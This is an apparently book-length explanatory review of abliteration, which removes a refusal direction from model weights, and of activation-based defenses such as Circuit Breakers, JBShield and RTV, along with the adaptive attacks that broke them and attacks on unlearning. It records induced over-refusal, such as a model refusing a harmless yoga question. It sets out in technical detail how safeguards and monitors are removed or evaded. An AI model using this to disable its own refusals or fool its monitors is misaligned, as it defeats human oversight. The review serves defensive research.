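Removing the refusal direction shows that safety training can leave a language model's refusals largely separable from its other abilities. An attacker who has the weights can stop most refusals with one small edit that barely affects how well the model does other tasks. The edit's success doesn't prove that refusal is a single thing inside the model, and researchers have since found more structure there.

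The prompt attacks described so far change only a model's input. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an attacker can also change the model itself. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this without retraining or any examples of harmful answers. Practitioners call this method abliteration.

### Finding and removing the direction

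In a language model, each token has a vector of activations, called its residual stream, that passes through all the layers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its own results to them. Arditi and colleagues recorded the vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the tokens that separate the end of the request from the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

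$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} h$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate that did best on a separate set of requests. Removing it had to stop refusals and adding it had to cause them, while changing other behavior as little as possible.

To remove a direction $r$ of length 1 from an activation $h$, the attacker computes

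$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r.$$

The product $r \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with $h = (4, 3)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $r \cdot h = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8$, and

$$h' = (4, 3) - 4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3) - (2.88, 3.84) = (1.12, -0.84).$$

The result has no component along $r$, since $0.6 \times 1.12 - 0.8 \times 0.84 = 0$. The projection leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to $r$ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token.

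In the opposite test, adding the difference between the averages to the activations at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

### Building the projection into the weights

An attacker can also make the change permanent. Everything in the residual stream is the output of some matrix $W$, which turns an input $a$ into $Wa$. Projecting that output gives

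$$Wa - r\,r^{\mathsf T}Wa = (W - r\,r^{\mathsf T}W)\,a,$$

so a model with $W' = W - r\,r^{\mathsf T}W$ in place of $W$ produces outputs that already lack the direction. Editing each matrix separately is enough because the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. If $(4, 3)$ is the sum of $(1, 2)$ from one layer and $(3, 1)$ from another, the projected parts are $(-0.32, 0.24)$ and $(1.44, -1.08)$, which again add up to $(1.12, -0.84)$.

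The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can run. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a model with 70 billion weights costs under $5 of computing.

### Thirteen models

The researchers tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablation stopped most of those refusals. They also measured how often the attack succeeded on six of the models, using the 159 requests of HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the results with and without the default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

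| Model | Unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for open-weight models. But the edited Llama 2 models still gave few harmful answers with the system prompt included, so the edit probably left some other source of refusal in place.

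Removing the refusal direction changed general ability little. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues note that many of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

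Abliteration tools vary in how much damage they do. Young (2025) compared four of them in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* and found that effects on GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model. Two tools that make a single pass over the weights lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models.

### Intact abilities under a removable refusal

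Removing the refusal direction gives better evidence about safety training than fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can also remove refusals. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers may have learned some of what it knows from them. Arditi and colleagues used only harmful requests, without answers, so whatever the edited models knew about answering them was there before the edit. Safety training had taught these models when to decline without removing their knowledge of how to answer.

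Removing the direction had little effect on other tests, which shows that refusal was also separable from other abilities. If the models had used the same direction for arithmetic or general knowledge, removing it would have damaged those too. Safety training may mostly have strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already present. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models already refuse some requests before they are trained as chatbots, and that refusal directions computed on the chat versions also work on the models before that training.

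The experiments show that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals and that adding it is enough to cause them. They do not prove that refusal consists of one direction, because several directions could each have both effects. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### One direction or many?

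In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to look for other refusal directions. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the direction to lower a loss with three parts. The first part is small when removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, the second when adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and the third when removing it leaves the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

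The search found whole regions of directions that work. Wollschläger and colleagues describe each region as a cone,

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\},$$

without the zero vector, where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another. Any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The difference between averages finds one such direction and gives no hint of the others.

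Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and found several. Removing their optimized directions also did less collateral damage. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference between averages lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimized direction lowered it to 56.7, so part of the damage came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

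Joad and colleagues computed separate refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks that a language model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding any of the directions had almost the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, each one raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing confusion or statements that the model has no body.

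Removing the directions gave a different picture. The table shows how many of the harmful requests that a model had refused it stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11, lowest to highest | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| One computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction computed from one kind of request often fails on others, but a single direction computed from a varied set removes most refusals. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. They found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal, and many that appear in only one or a few. Some of the poor transfer may also be due to noise, since they computed each direction from only 32 requests of each type.

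These results support a weaker version of the original claim. Models represent refusal with many features, but those features overlap enough that an attacker can usually switch refusal off by removing one well-chosen direction. A defender who protects one known direction may still leave others open to attack.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model might recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, *HARC* (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. The two directions diverge in certain layers, most clearly in the late layers of Llama, and the paper found the same pattern in five model families. Where the directions are nearly at right angles, an input could in principle activate one without the other, and *HARC* suggests that some jailbreaks may exploit this. A study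 by Zhao and colleagues, cited in Young's 2025 comparison of tools, supports the idea. It found that jailbreaks suppressed refusal without changing the model's internal judgment that the request was harmful.

By contrast, an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), reported that successful jailbreaks also weakened the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested. However, the jailbreaks that weakened it most weren't the most successful ones. The researchers also checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it causes refusals, which is how Arditi and colleagues identified a refusal direction, so they may have been measuring a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

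If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, abliteration cuts the link between recognizing harm and refusing. A defense could then try to restore that link or use the harmfulness signal directly, as long as an attacker can't remove that signal as easily as the refusal direction.

### Training on longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) blamed the weakness on how models are taught to refuse. Standard refusals are short and nearly identical, which might concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. The researchers had GPT-4o write longer responses to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for refusing. They then fine-tuned three small models on these responses and 5,711 ordinary ones.

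Next they attacked the retrained models with abliteration. They recomputed the candidate directions on each model and kept the direction that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, retrained | Coherent responses, retrained and ablated | MMLU of retrained model, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
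| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Ablation lowered the scores of two of the models by roughly five more points, which fits the idea that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. Comparing these models with ones fine-tuned on short refusals to the same requests would show whether the longer format or just the additional training was responsible.

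The attack re-estimated the direction on the retrained model, but it was not otherwise adapted to the defense and still removed only one direction at a time. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evaluations of such defenses and lists no other attack on this one, but does not test the defense itself. No later paper seems to have attacked it directly. The 90% figure therefore doesn't cover attacks that remove several directions or don't rely on directions at all.

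Abu Shairah and colleagues may also have overstated the defense's effectiveness, because their judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, so an evasive or garbled response could count as a refusal. Brugere and colleagues found that this problem matters in practice. One defense nearly eliminated harmful answers on a small Llama model, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

Similar defenses have done worse against new attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposed ART, which trains a model to keep refusing while the training program simulates ablation of the refusal direction. Abliteration had a 93% success rate on an ordinary model and 49% on a model trained with ART. When Brugere and colleagues tested ART on Qwen2.5 7B, plain ablation gave a harm score of 0.16, where 1 is the worst. Heretic, an open-source tool that automatically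 searches for the best layer and strength for the ablation, raised the score to 0.60. Researchers have also used abliteration against models trained to forget dangerous knowledge and models trained to resist retraining.

A third approach plants a decoy direction so that the attacker estimates and removes the wrong one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that decoys reduced the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that an attacker who re-estimates the direction brings the success rate back up to 65%. Defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients failed in much the same way in 2018.

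Brugere and colleagues' own defense, INSEP, tries to remove the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the attacker measures. It trains the model to keep refusing while the two kinds of request become hard to tell apart along the refusal direction. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the harm score under Heretic from 0.85 to 0.17. However, the attackers drew their requests from largely the same sources as INSEP's training data, and none of them used optimization to find a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues had done on ordinary models. On a small Llama model, just 100 steps of fine-tuning defeated INSEP and the six other defenses in the study, leaving all their harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

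### Newer open-weight models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, has reported that removing a direction works well on older models but poorly on the latest ones. His alternative, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that its outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, and it does this without estimating a direction.

Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models. Young ran 100 automated trials of each method on each model, limiting how much the edit could change the first word of answers to harmless requests. A separate model then judged the responses to 972 other harmful requests. The table lists the percentage each model refused, with the older model first. The third column averages three direction-based methods, or four for the last pair.

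| Older and newer model | Unedited | Direction-based methods | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 31.3, 42.1 | 6.1, 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 61.4, 66.1 | 26.6, 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 21.5, 58.3 | 13.3, 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 14.5, 13.2 | 4.9, 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 24.8, 42.1 | 4.7, 18.9 |

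Whether refusal became harder to remove depended on the model and the method. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account best, since direction-based methods lost much of their effect on the newer model and ARA did not. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA was the method that got much worse. Testing only one method can therefore be misleading. On Gemma-4-31B, the basic difference-in-averages method left 90.1% of requests refused, slightly more than the unedited model refused, while ARA left 0.6%.

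Most of the differences are uncertain because Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When he repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and the difference between the two models under ARA disappeared. Only the OLMo increase under direction-based methods exceeded this variation by both of his estimates. The small increase for Gemma came entirely from a set of malicious-code requests that Young compiled himself, and it reversed on the public test sets.

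The design of a model can also interfere with the edit. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of the removed direction. Young corrected one method for this, and refusals on Gemma-4-31B fell by 19.9 points, but its average score on five ability tests also fell, by 21.4 points. On Olmo-3.1-32B, refusals fell by only 7.5 points, so the rescaling doesn't explain most of that model's resistance. Another possible explanation Young mentions is that training on refusals with more varied openings can make them harder to remove with a single direction, and an experiment on a much smaller OLMo model supports this. That would fit the reasoning behind extended refusals, but nobody has checked whether it explains the newer OLMo model's resistance.

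An attacker would use whichever method works best on a given model. Under the most effective method for each model, the newer models still refused between 0.6% and 18.0% of the requests, compared with 3.6% to 26.6% for the older ones. Young's limits on the search also made the newer models look more resistant than they are. Other people had already published modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, with average ability scores within one point of the originals.

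## Do defenses that work on a model's internal representations hold up?

Most of these defenses have not held up against attackers who adapt. Circuit Breakers, the best known of them, kept the average attack success rate below 4% in its inventors' tests on Llama 3, but the strongest later attacks succeeded on between half and all of the requests tested. The attack success rate against JBShield, which inspects activations for signs of a jailbreak, rose from a reported 0% to about 50% under adaptive attacks. JBShield's proposed successor has done better so far, though the adaptive attacks on it were probably weak.

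No filter or training set covers every way an attacker can phrase a harmful request. But a model that answers has to compute much the same harmful content each time, so its activations might share a signature across phrasings. A defender who could find and block that signature wouldn't need to predict the phrasing. The discovery of the refusal direction made this approach plausible.

### How Circuit Breakers works

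In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a model's activations while it writes a harmful answer. They argued that these activations don't depend on which attack prompted the answer, so one round of training could protect against attacks nobody has invented yet.

The researchers trained a copy of a finished chat model and kept the original for comparison. One training set contained harmful answers without the requests that led to them, because a chat model that reads the request tends to refuse and so never produces the activations that the training is supposed to change. The other set contained ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, some extra refusals.

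Let $h$ be the original model's activation at some point in a text and $h'$ the copy's activation at the same point. On harmful text the loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big),$$

and on ordinary text it is

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \|h - h'\|_2.$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$. The copy starts with the same activation, so the cosine is 1. If training moves $h'$ to $(5, 0)$, the cosine falls to $15/25 = 0.6$, and at $(4, -3)$ it is 0. The two activations are then at right angles, and the maximum in the formula removes any reason to push further. The second loss is zero only if ordinary text produces the same activations as before. At step $t$ of $T$, the training program minimizes

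$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training therefore begins by only disrupting harmful text and ends by giving both goals equal weight.

The loss doesn't determine where the harmful activations should go, and in practice the model often produces gibberish. When Zou and colleagues gave it the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations diverged from the original model's starting at the tenth layer, before it had generated a word.

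### The original claims

The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for some of the ten settings in the original evaluation.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes the request directly | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | Has another language model rewrite the request | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | Optimizes a suffix with gradients | 44.5% | 2.5% |
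| Prefilling | Writes the start of the model's answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embedding | Optimizes the input vectors directly, without real tokens | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Representation attack | Shifts activations along a refusal-related direction | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten | | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The average on Mistral 7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on ability tests dropped by less than 1%, although the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

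Zou and colleagues limited their claim to harmful content in single-turn conversations, where the attacker sends one message. They called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong" but included it to represent the worst case.

One of their results suggested that the signature was less universal than they hoped. They trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, and each model's protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar those were to its training data. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on a broad one.

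### The first breaks

The embedding attack's 9.6% success rate was a warning sign. An attacker who can set the input vectors to any values resembles an image attacker who can change an image without limit, and in 2018 a success rate below 100% for such an image attack was one of the symptoms of obfuscated gradients. The comparison is imperfect, because no theorem guarantees that some input will draw a given answer from a language model. But within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the embedding attack from the original evaluation and succeeded 100% of the time on both released models, as Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield*.

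That result refutes a number the defense's inventors had published, so the attack falls within the threat model they tested. It matters less for a model behind a chat window, because users there can't set input vectors. Someone who has downloaded the weights can set them, but could also try to remove the defense with further training.

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, reported that the attacks in the original evaluation, including those made of real text, all tried to make the model begin its answer with a stock phrase of agreement. When they targeted a different opening, the defended model was moderately vulnerable. It broke easily under an attack that optimized its internal activations, even when they required the attack text to read fluently.

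### People with half an hour

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced testers an ordinary chat interface, with no access to the model's weights or probabilities. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, each for at most 30 minutes. An answer counted as harmful only if human reviewers and a language model both classified it that way.

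The human testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against Circuit Breakers. Six automated attacks succeeded on only 8.3%, even counting a request as broken if any one of them worked. On Cygnet, a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations, the testers succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported 0% for every attack except the embedding attack, though differences in setup make that comparison inexact. The testers broke Cygnet more often than plain Circuit Breakers, although Cygnet had looked safer in automated tests.

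More than 90% of the successful attacks took several turns, so most of this result does not bear on the single-turn claim. It still matters for any chatbot, since users normally send more than one message. Circuit Breakers also did best of the four defenses in the study. Attack success rates against the other three ranged from 70.4% to 87.9%.

Some testers reported that the model began producing gibberish at certain words, and that substituting or redefining those words often avoided this. This suggests that training had partly tied the mechanism to particular words. But the model had learned more than a list of words, since a reader commenting on *breaking circuit breakers* noted that it also rejected a euphemism for murder and harmful requests in French.

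### The same words with different activations

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) investigates why multi-turn attacks succeed. It uses Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's replies until the model gives an answer it would normally refuse. An automated version succeeded in 54.2% of trials against the circuit-breaker model, slightly less often than against ordinary Llama 3.

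They then took the final harmful answers from five successful conversations and ran each one through the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. A small classifier, or probe, was used to classify each token as part of a harmful answer or not, based on the activations. The probe was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. On the Crescendo answers, it labeled fewer tokens harmful as more of the conversation was included, usually with a sharp drop once the context included a second turn. When a direct request replaced the conversation, the activations moved back toward those of the harmful examples.

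The central assumption of Circuit Breakers is that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how the attacker obtained it. The results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that they do, so training on answers without their context can miss some of these activations. However, the sample was only five conversations, and the paper offers this only as a possible explanation for how attacks get past the defense.

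They also pasted each conversation into a single message. The activations hardly changed and the attack generally still worked, so its success doesn't seem to depend on the number of turns. This isn't a practical jailbreak, because the attacker would have to write the model's earlier replies, but it weakens the view that Crescendo beats the defense only because multi-turn attacks are outside the defense's scope.

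### Single-turn attacks with a better objective

Attacks built without the defense in mind continued to do badly. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model trained on an undefended Llama 2 to generate large numbers of adversarial suffixes. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded against a circuit-breaker version of Llama 2 on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of 520 from another set.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) changes what the attacker optimizes. GCG normally maximizes the probability of a fixed opening that agrees to help, but a model can produce that opening and then continue harmlessly. The loss is therefore inconsistent, meaning that a better score doesn't always make the attack more successful. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with some losses used to test image defenses.

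The new objective is the expected harmfulness of whatever the model would actually write. The attacker samples several answers $y_i$ to the current prompt $x$, has a judge give each a harm score $R_i$, and estimates the gradient as

$$\sum_i \big(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\big)\,\nabla_x \log P(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average score of the other answers. With scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The attack therefore makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. GCG with this objective raised the success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 2% to 50%. The attack needs the weights, but it sends one message made of real tokens, as the GCG attack in the original evaluation did, so it is well within the original threat model.

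In the 2025 study of twelve defenses by Nasr and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning attacker reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. The attacker used no weights or gradients, but it needed output probabilities, which many chat services withhold. Its score combined a judge's verdict with the probability that the defended model gave to a target text. The attacking model also received the methods section of the Circuit Breakers paper and had 32 sessions for each request. This result is the clearest refutation of the paper's original claim, because the attack was within the claim's scope and removed almost all of the reported protection.

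Researchers still build on Circuit Breakers. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) includes its loss in a new defense, but warns that a model could learn to shift or disguise its harmful activations without making harmful outputs much less likely. This could happen because the loss measures only the activations.

### What JBShield measures

JBShield checks each incoming prompt for two signals, without changing the model's weights. The "toxic" signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" signal separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones. An ordinary harmful request, which the model can refuse without help, should trigger only the toxic signal, while a jailbreak should trigger both.

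To find the toxic direction $v_t$, the defender picks the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, subtracts the activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones, and takes the main direction of these differences. A new prompt with activation $h$ then gets the score

$$s_t = \cos\big(h - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\ v_t\big),$$

where $\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average activation of the harmless examples. The jailbreak score $s_j$ works the same way, with plain harmful prompts as the reference point. JBShield needs examples of each type of jailbreak to compute it. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A second component then changes the activations, strengthening the toxic signal and weakening the jailbreak signal so that the model refuses.

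JBShield's developers tested it against an adaptive version of GCG and reported a 0% attack success rate. Derya and Sunar note that the developers didn't describe the attack's loss function in detail or release its code.

### How JBShield failed

Derya and Sunar attacked it on Llama 3 8B with full knowledge of the model and the detector. They first optimized suffixes that only suppressed the refusal direction. The toxic check caught 92.8% of these and the jailbreak check caught all of them, which left a success rate of 6.1%.

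Next, the attacker ignored refusal and tried to lower the detector's scores. Lowering only the jailbreak score was easy but never produced a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 50.0% of the time when it lowered only the toxic score. The jailbreak score rose in response, but this didn't matter because the detection rule requires both signals and the attacker had removed one.

The final attack, JB-GCG, suppresses the refusal direction and the toxic score together, and its best success rate was 53.4%. The success rates for both attacks count only the requests for which the search produced a suffix. Out of the original 100 requests, both attacks succeeded on 47, so there is little evidence that the combined objective helps, and most of the success comes from the weakness in JBShield's rule.

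JBShield's second component reduced JB-GCG's best result to 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind gave attack success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%, with no steady improvement. The jailbreak check fired on every suffix in the 53.4% run, so a rule that flagged either signal would have caught them all, but an attacker would then have optimized against that rule.

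### The proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar noticed that their successful suffixes left a recognizable pattern along the refusal direction, which separated harmless prompts from harmful ones. JB-GCG prompts fell between the two groups at layer 18 and moved back toward the harmful side by layer 32.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. It then computes the distance from $f$ to the typical values for harmless prompts,

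$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is their average and $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers vary together. This Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the normal variation. RTV computes the same distance for plain harmful prompts and flags any prompt that is far from both groups.

RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts with a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal prompts, and 81.1% with a threshold meant to flag 1%. It needs no examples of jailbreaks. It matched or beat JBShield on six of nine older types of jailbreak and did worse on the other three. It did worst on PAIR, whose fluent rewrites of a request resemble harmless prompts. RTV detected 58% of those, while JBShield detected 77%.

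Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many steps as JB-GCG needed against JBShield. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. But their own measurements seem to conflict with that explanation, since suppressing refusal moved prompts toward the harmless side at layer 18. More likely, the attack is difficult because a suffix's effect changes between layers, which makes matching all 15 numbers harder than matching one.

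The attack itself may also have been weak. To evade RTV, it adds the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

to the loss, where $d$ is the distance to the harmless group, $\lambda$ is a weight and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. This term gets smaller as $d$ grows, so minimizing it as printed would push a prompt away from the harmless group. That could be a misprint. But even with the sign reversed, the term has little pull on a distant prompt. At the weight they chose, moving from the median distance of a JB-GCG prompt (7.1) to that of a normal one (2.7) changes the loss by about 0.01, whereas each refusal term can change it by up to 2. They did try larger weights on 20 prompts and found that these worked less well. An attack that minimized $d$ directly would be a better test. So would an adaptive version of PAIR, since RTV already misses 42% of its prompts.

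### Are high-dimensional activations hard to control?

One argument for monitoring activations is that an attacker would have too much to control. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer. An attacker may be able to get a single filter score below a threshold, but making thousands of numbers look harmless while the model writes something harmful sounds much harder.

Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can get past leading activation-based detectors, including some that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations. Derya and Sunar conclude that the number of dimensions isn't what makes a detector robust, and they don't claim that it makes RTV robust.

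A detector reduces an activation's thousands of numbers to one or two scores, and an attacker only has to make those scores pass, so counting dimensions doesn't show how hard the detector is to evade. JBShield read full activation vectors but failed because one of its two scores dropped. An attacker who can set 20 input vectors directly also has $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ numbers to adjust, far more than a detector reads at one token and layer.

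The argument is more plausible for an attacker who can only choose words, because text is harder to optimize. But JB-GCG suffixes consist of real tokens, and they defeated JBShield about half the time. Crescendo used ordinary-looking questions and didn't optimize activations. It led the model to write harmful answers, and an otherwise nearly perfect probe classified most of their activations as benign.

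## Do attacks on unlearning recover knowledge or teach it again?

Attacks on unlearning mostly recover knowledge that was still in the model's weights. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove or suppress chosen knowledge, and the standard methods of 2024 mainly suppressed it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts. Other forgotten facts came back too, although nobody could have inferred them from the retrained ones. Models that never learned the material resist attacks for longer, because the attacker has to teach it to them.

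Refusal training and most representation-based defenses leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are designed to stop the model from revealing it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so that a jailbreak can't elicit it.

### A model that never saw the data

Unlearning began with privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, and the sure way to delete it from a model is to train the model again without it. For a large language model that costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper changes that give the same result. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the goal with three output distributions. The original model has $p_0$, a model retrained without the unwanted data would have $p^*$, and unlearning looks for

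$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p,\, p^*),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions that a given method can reach. The ideal unlearned model answers every question as the retrained one would, including questions that have nothing to do with the forgotten data.

This definition compares only outputs, and two models can give the same answers while one still has the knowledge in its weights. Ren and colleagues therefore sort methods by their inventors' intent. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable, is meant to remove knowledge. Other methods are meant only to suppress its effects, and Ren and colleagues put RMU, the best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, in that group.

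### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. The developer needs a forget set, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set, such as general biology. Training then pushes the activations that the forget set produces at a chosen layer toward a random vector. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the loss for a text $x$ as

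$$\sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2,$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ sets its length. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Suppose activations have two numbers and the target $c\,u$ is $(10, 0)$. A token with $h = (3, 4)$ has a loss of $49 + 16 = 65$, and one with $h = (9, 1)$ has a loss of 2. Training moves both toward $(10, 0)$, so later layers receive nearly the same meaningless input whatever the dangerous text was about. In practice the model writes gibberish when such a topic comes up.

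Nathaniel Li and colleagues published RMU in 2024 with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each has four options, so a successful method should bring the score close to the 25% expected from guessing and leave other abilities intact.

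RMU's developers assumed an attacker without access to the weights, and they had already found that fine-tuning on the forget set undoes the method. An attack that uses the weights is therefore outside what they claimed to defend against. It is still evidence about whether the knowledge is gone, which is what matters to anyone who wants to release an open-weight model.

### Ten samples from outside the forgotten material

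In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, that had been trained with RMU. For comparison, they trained a second version with negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent, and a third with ordinary refusal training, which taught the model to prefer a refusal over the correct answer. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model couldn't score low just by declining to choose.

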